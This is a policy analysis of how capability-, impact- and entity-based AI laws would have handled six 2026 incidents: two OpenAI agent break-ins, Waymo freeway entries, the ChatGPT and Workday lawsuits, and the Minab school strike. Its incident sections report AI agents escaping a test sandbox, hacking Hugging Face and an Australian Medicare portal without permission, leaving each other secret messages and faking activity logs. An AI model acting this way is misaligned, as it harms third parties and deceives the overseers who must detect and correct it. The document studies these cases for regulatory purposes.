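Legislators can exempt small firms, as California does in its rules on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules generally apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's new law has no size exemption and also covers nonprofits.

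An exemption based on revenue makes sense for frontier models, which are expensive to train. It works badly for high-impact systems, because a thirty-person company that makes a triage classifier could put as many patients at risk as a large one. The EU has a better approach, which simplifies small firms' paperwork but keeps most of the substantive requirements. A regulator could also supply test data and a standard report, so that each small company wouldn't have to pay a consultant to design its own.

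There is little evidence that rules slow the adoption of AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the city's disclosure law. This is a single case, and nobody knows whether the tools were any good. The FDA's stricter rules haven't kept AI devices off the market.

A shortage of regulatory staff is a more serious objection to broad laws. Checking 10,000 high-impact systems for five days each would take 50,000 working days, or about 230 inspectors for a year. But a regulator doesn't need to check every system. It could pick one in 20 at random from a public register each year, and checking those would take 11 or 12 inspectors. Tax authorities similarly audit only a fraction of returns.

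More inspectors wouldn't have fixed everything in New York City. The department could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help judging the audits, but according to DLA Piper it didn't. The EU may have a more basic problem, since enforcement there can't begin until member states set up their authorities (Data Protection Report, 2026).

### Which faults come from the scope

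A useful test is whether a fault would disappear if the same legislature covered only frontier models.

Developers would still decide for themselves whether they have crossed a compute threshold, just as employers decide whether their recruiters rely on software, and both have reasons to keep bad results quiet. The same remedies apply to both: a public register, a signed statement from any company that claims an exemption, and penalties larger than the benefit of staying silent. The EU already requires companies to register when they claim an exception from its high-risk list, and New York City could introduce a similar rule for employers.

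Other faults come from how New York City's law assigns responsibility for audits. Employers must commission them, but the software company usually has the training data and the details of the tool's inner workings that a thorough auditor needs. If the law had made the software company mainly responsible for testing, one good audit could have served many employers.

The city's misrouted calls are purely an enforcement problem, and a frontier law with a badly run hotline would have the same problem. The EU's unfinished standards are a timing problem, but the broad high-risk list makes the delay worse because each kind of product may need its own standards.

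Impact-based scope does create two difficulties. A regulator has many more companies to supervise, and the boundary between important and trivial uses will always produce hard cases, as it did with the job advertisement and Texas's HB 1709. Good drafting can reduce these difficulties but not remove them.

Capability-based scope avoids these difficulties, but only by leaving the makers of hiring tools and triage classifiers uncovered.

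## Which rules would have covered recent AI incidents?

This section compares the scopes using six recent cases. Two are break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own. The others are driverless cars on a closed freeway, lawsuits over ChatGPT, a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, and a military strike on a school in Iran.

The comparison assumes that each kind of law was already in force wherever the incident happened. Capability-based scope means a frontier law like California's SB 53. Impact-based scope means a list of uses like the EU's, or a rule for one kind of product. Entity-based scope means Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on general AI. A law can cover a company without requiring anything about the danger that caused the harm, so it isn't enough to ask whether the company was covered.

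### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. While trying to get the answers to the test, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data shared by developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did much of this, together with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack, citing an investigation by the testing group METR. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

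SB 53 covers OpenAI as a company. A list of high-risk uses would not have covered the break-in, because nobody was using the models to hire people or treat patients. According to cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the EU AI Act's rules for powerful models also imposed no clear duty to report it, because the Act exempts testing before release. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, applies throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Entity-based scope fits best because it doesn't depend on whether a model has been released.

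The most useful thing OpenAI could have disclosed was that its agents had been communicating with each other in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in an internal system in early July. A regulator who knew this might have asked whether the test environment was secure. Publishing the models' hacking scores before release would have been too late to prevent the harm, which happened while OpenAI was measuring those scores.

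The company had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full ability. It thinks the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. If so, a regulator would have learned more from the test conditions than from the result.

### Was the break-in reportable?

On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In December AB 1's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote that it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including this one, had met that threshold.

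Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the break-in killed or injured no one. A California Assembly analysis lists this requirement among the amendments legislators made before passing the law, so an earlier draft might have covered a loss of control in which nobody was hurt.

The remaining category is deception. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. But SB 53 counts deception only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

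OpenAI designed the agents' evaluation to measure hacking, not deceit, so on a literal reading the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked another company without being asked, which seems relevant because the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the risks it addresses, but the damage was small. The clause also applies only to frontier models, so whether it covers this incident depends partly on whether the research model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

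The state official may therefore have been right, but the text doesn't settle the question. AB 1 would settle it for future cases by requiring reports of incidents like those of summer 2026. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which matter because OpenAI restricted the investigation that did take place. It limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to 18 days of activity, starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked.

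SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any mentioned the warning signs in May. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even if nothing has changed.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

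OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore took about 58 days to discover the breach and about 26 more to notify the government.

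A reporting deadline that starts on discovery can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. A report would have been due by about 18 August under New York's 72-hour deadline and by about 30 August under California's 15-day deadline. But neither state's law would clearly have required one, because the breach injured nobody and only the deception clause could have applied.

Incident reports need a recipient who is ready to act on them, and the Australian side was slow as well. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox, and the agency that runs the portal read it the next day. The agency did not tell Australia's cyber-intelligence service until 15 September, and it did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

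An impact-based rule for medical products would not have covered the model, which wasn't diagnosing or treating anyone. An entity-based law would have covered OpenAI and could have required it to disclose how much of its agents' activity it monitored and how quickly it found problems. This requirement probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, but it might have shortened the 58 days, because OpenAI found the breach in records it already had.

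### Waymo and the crash-reporting order

On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway near Burlingame, California, that construction crews had closed. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the first incident involved no injuries or collisions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways.

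A frontier law would not have covered the cars, because driving software isn't a general-purpose model. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google and spends far more than $1 billion a year on general AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger would cover the cars only if the law treated Alphabet as one company and extended its duties to driving software.

The United States already has an impact-based rule for these cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has ordered certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they must report:

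- within five days, any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- within five days, any crash of a self-driving vehicle after which a vehicle has to be towed;
- by the middle of the following month, most less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles that damage property.

The order also covers prototypes on public roads, because it applies based on where a vehicle drives rather than whether anyone can buy it. A similar rule for AI agents could apply as soon as an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission. That rule would have covered both of OpenAI's break-ins.

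A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the deadline for a crash report, so companies can't wait until they have verified what happened. NHTSA publishes most of the data, but companies can ask it to withhold the written description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that reporting takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

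Yet the order didn't require Waymo to report the freeway incident if its cars hit nothing, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies. SB 53 and the crash order have opposite scopes but share a weakness, since both mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

California could act anyway because Waymo needs a state permit. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV imposed restrictions after Waymo vehicles drove into construction zones in May. In June the company filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. Disclosure had therefore informed regulators of the problem, but the cars still entered another closed road in November.

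A test of how reliably the cars recognise closed roads could have changed the outcome if Waymo had needed to pass it before resuming freeway rides. The DMV now wants this kind of evidence before it lifts the ban. Waymo's general safety figures wouldn't have revealed the fault. The company says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they could achieve that without reliably recognising closed lanes.

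### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, an October 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court would have to decide in each case whether the chatbot contributed to the harm.

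A frontier law can cover ChatGPT's developer and still miss nearly all of these alleged harms. SB 53 addresses mass harm from a single incident, but the alleged harms happened to one user at a time. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that AB 1 would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not cover a suicide after months of conversation, because it isn't among the dangers SB 53 lists, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. AB 1 would have to widen that list too.

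The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't help much either. But a trigger based on actual use would cover ChatGPT if OpenAI's records showed that many people, including children, confided in it. OpenAI might then have to test how the chatbot responds to distressed users over long conversations and publish how often it gives dangerous replies.

Such a result might have changed some outcomes. Parents and schools could have used it to decide whether to allow the chatbot, and a bad score on OpenAI's website would have made it harder for the company to advertise the product as safe. But a user in crisis is unlikely to read a test report, so most of the benefit would have to come from OpenAI fixing the product.

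### The Workday lawsuit

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to large employers. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the company's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California allowed him in 2024 to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

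Workday is the easiest case for impact-based scope, because hiring is on the EU's list of high-risk uses and ranking applicants doesn't require a powerful model. A compute threshold or a spending trigger would cover Workday only if the company trained frontier models or spent heavily on general AI research.

The useful test result is the share of applicants in each group who pass the screening. New York City's law requires figures like these, but only for sex and race. An employer could publish a complete audit without any results by age, the basis of the claim that now covers other applicants. A law that requires test results has to specify which groups the company must compare.

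Disclosing the right figures would have had a better chance of changing the outcome in the Workday case than in any of the others. Employers could have adjusted the tool or bought another one, and applicants could have complained well before they had been rejected 100 times. The figures wouldn't prove discrimination, because older and younger applicants may differ in other ways. Workday's customers also set their own requirements, so an average across all of them could hide a problem at one employer.

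### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

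Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

The number of deaths is well above SB 53's threshold, but the law would almost certainly not apply. The text in AGORA excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. Even if a court found the strike unlawful, the law would cover it only if the model had contributed in one of the listed ways, and it is unclear whether suggesting targets for a person to approve counts. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the exclusion because lawful government activity can still endanger people, as nuclear tests in Nevada did.

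The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, although an impact-based law would seem to suit them because few uses of software have more serious consequences. An entity-based law could cover Anthropic, but the company would still know little about how the military used its model.

A useful test would measure how often the system suggests a target from outdated data, and how often the person reviewing the suggestion notices the problem. Probably only commanders and legislators with security clearance would see the results. If officials did ignore warnings, another warning might not have saved the children.

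### Coverage of the six incidents

| Incident | Capability-based | Impact-based | Entity-based | Most useful result to disclose | Could it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Company covered; unclear whether the incident was reportable | No | Yes | Agents' unexpected behaviour in May | Possibly, if a regulator had acted before July |
| Medicare portal | Company covered; incident probably not reportable | No | Yes | How much agent activity OpenAI monitored | Earlier discovery, but probably not prevention |
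| Waymo on a closed freeway | No | Yes, but the crash order doesn't count near misses | Only through Alphabet | How reliably cars recognise closed roads | Yes, if freeway access had depended on it |
| ChatGPT lawsuits | Company covered; these harms mostly not | Only if actual use counts | Company covered; depends on its duties | Replies to distressed users in long conversations | Possibly, mainly by making OpenAI fix the product |
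| Workday lawsuit | No | Yes | Probably not | Pass rates by age, race and disability | Quite likely, if the software was at fault |
| Minab school strike | Almost certainly not | No, because of the military exemption | Developer perhaps; military use no | Errors from outdated data, and how often staff catch them | Unknown |

The entries for entity-based scope are the most generous, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has never been enacted. A legislature that adopted it might narrow the duties under pressure, as California did with SB 53's incident rules. The impact-based entries depend on existing lists of uses, and adding one use to a list could change a "no" to a "yes".

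### Limits of the incident record

Counting the entries in each column would be a poor way to choose a scope because the six incidents aren't a random sample. OpenAI features in three of them partly because it published information that competitors might have withheld. Bauer-Kahan notes that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too. A developer that looks for incidents less carefully, or doesn't report them, will appear to have a better record.

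Lawsuits and news stories over-represent harm that somebody can see and connect to a product. Mobley noticed a pattern only after a great many rejections, so the record probably understates the harm from ordinary high-impact systems. It also omits incidents that good testing prevented.

Public databases don't solve this, because they rely largely on the same news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents automatically. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), covers the Hugging Face break-in. Another, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), seems to describe the same event but names a different product, so anyone counting entries would count the break-in twice.

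Mandatory reports are better but still need checking. NHTSA warns that its data can include the same crash more than once, and some companies reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones, or the reverse.

Past incidents are also weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose frontier models have caused no catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release. By the same rule of thumb as for a hospital's test conversations, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year (3 ÷ 4), or one every 16 months. That limit is far too high to show that the technology is safe. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, although the models keep becoming more capable. Supporters of frontier rules therefore can't rest their case on past disasters, but the lack of them doesn't prove that the danger is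 small.

Disclosure before release also can't reveal what nobody tested. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skill and did not expect them to cooperate in attacking a real company. On the Medicare task the model was doing health research, so even an excellent report on its medical accuracy could have completely missed the danger. Requiring developers to list what they haven't tested, as makers of reusable aviation software must do for their customers, would expose some of these gaps, but not dangers that nobody had imagined.
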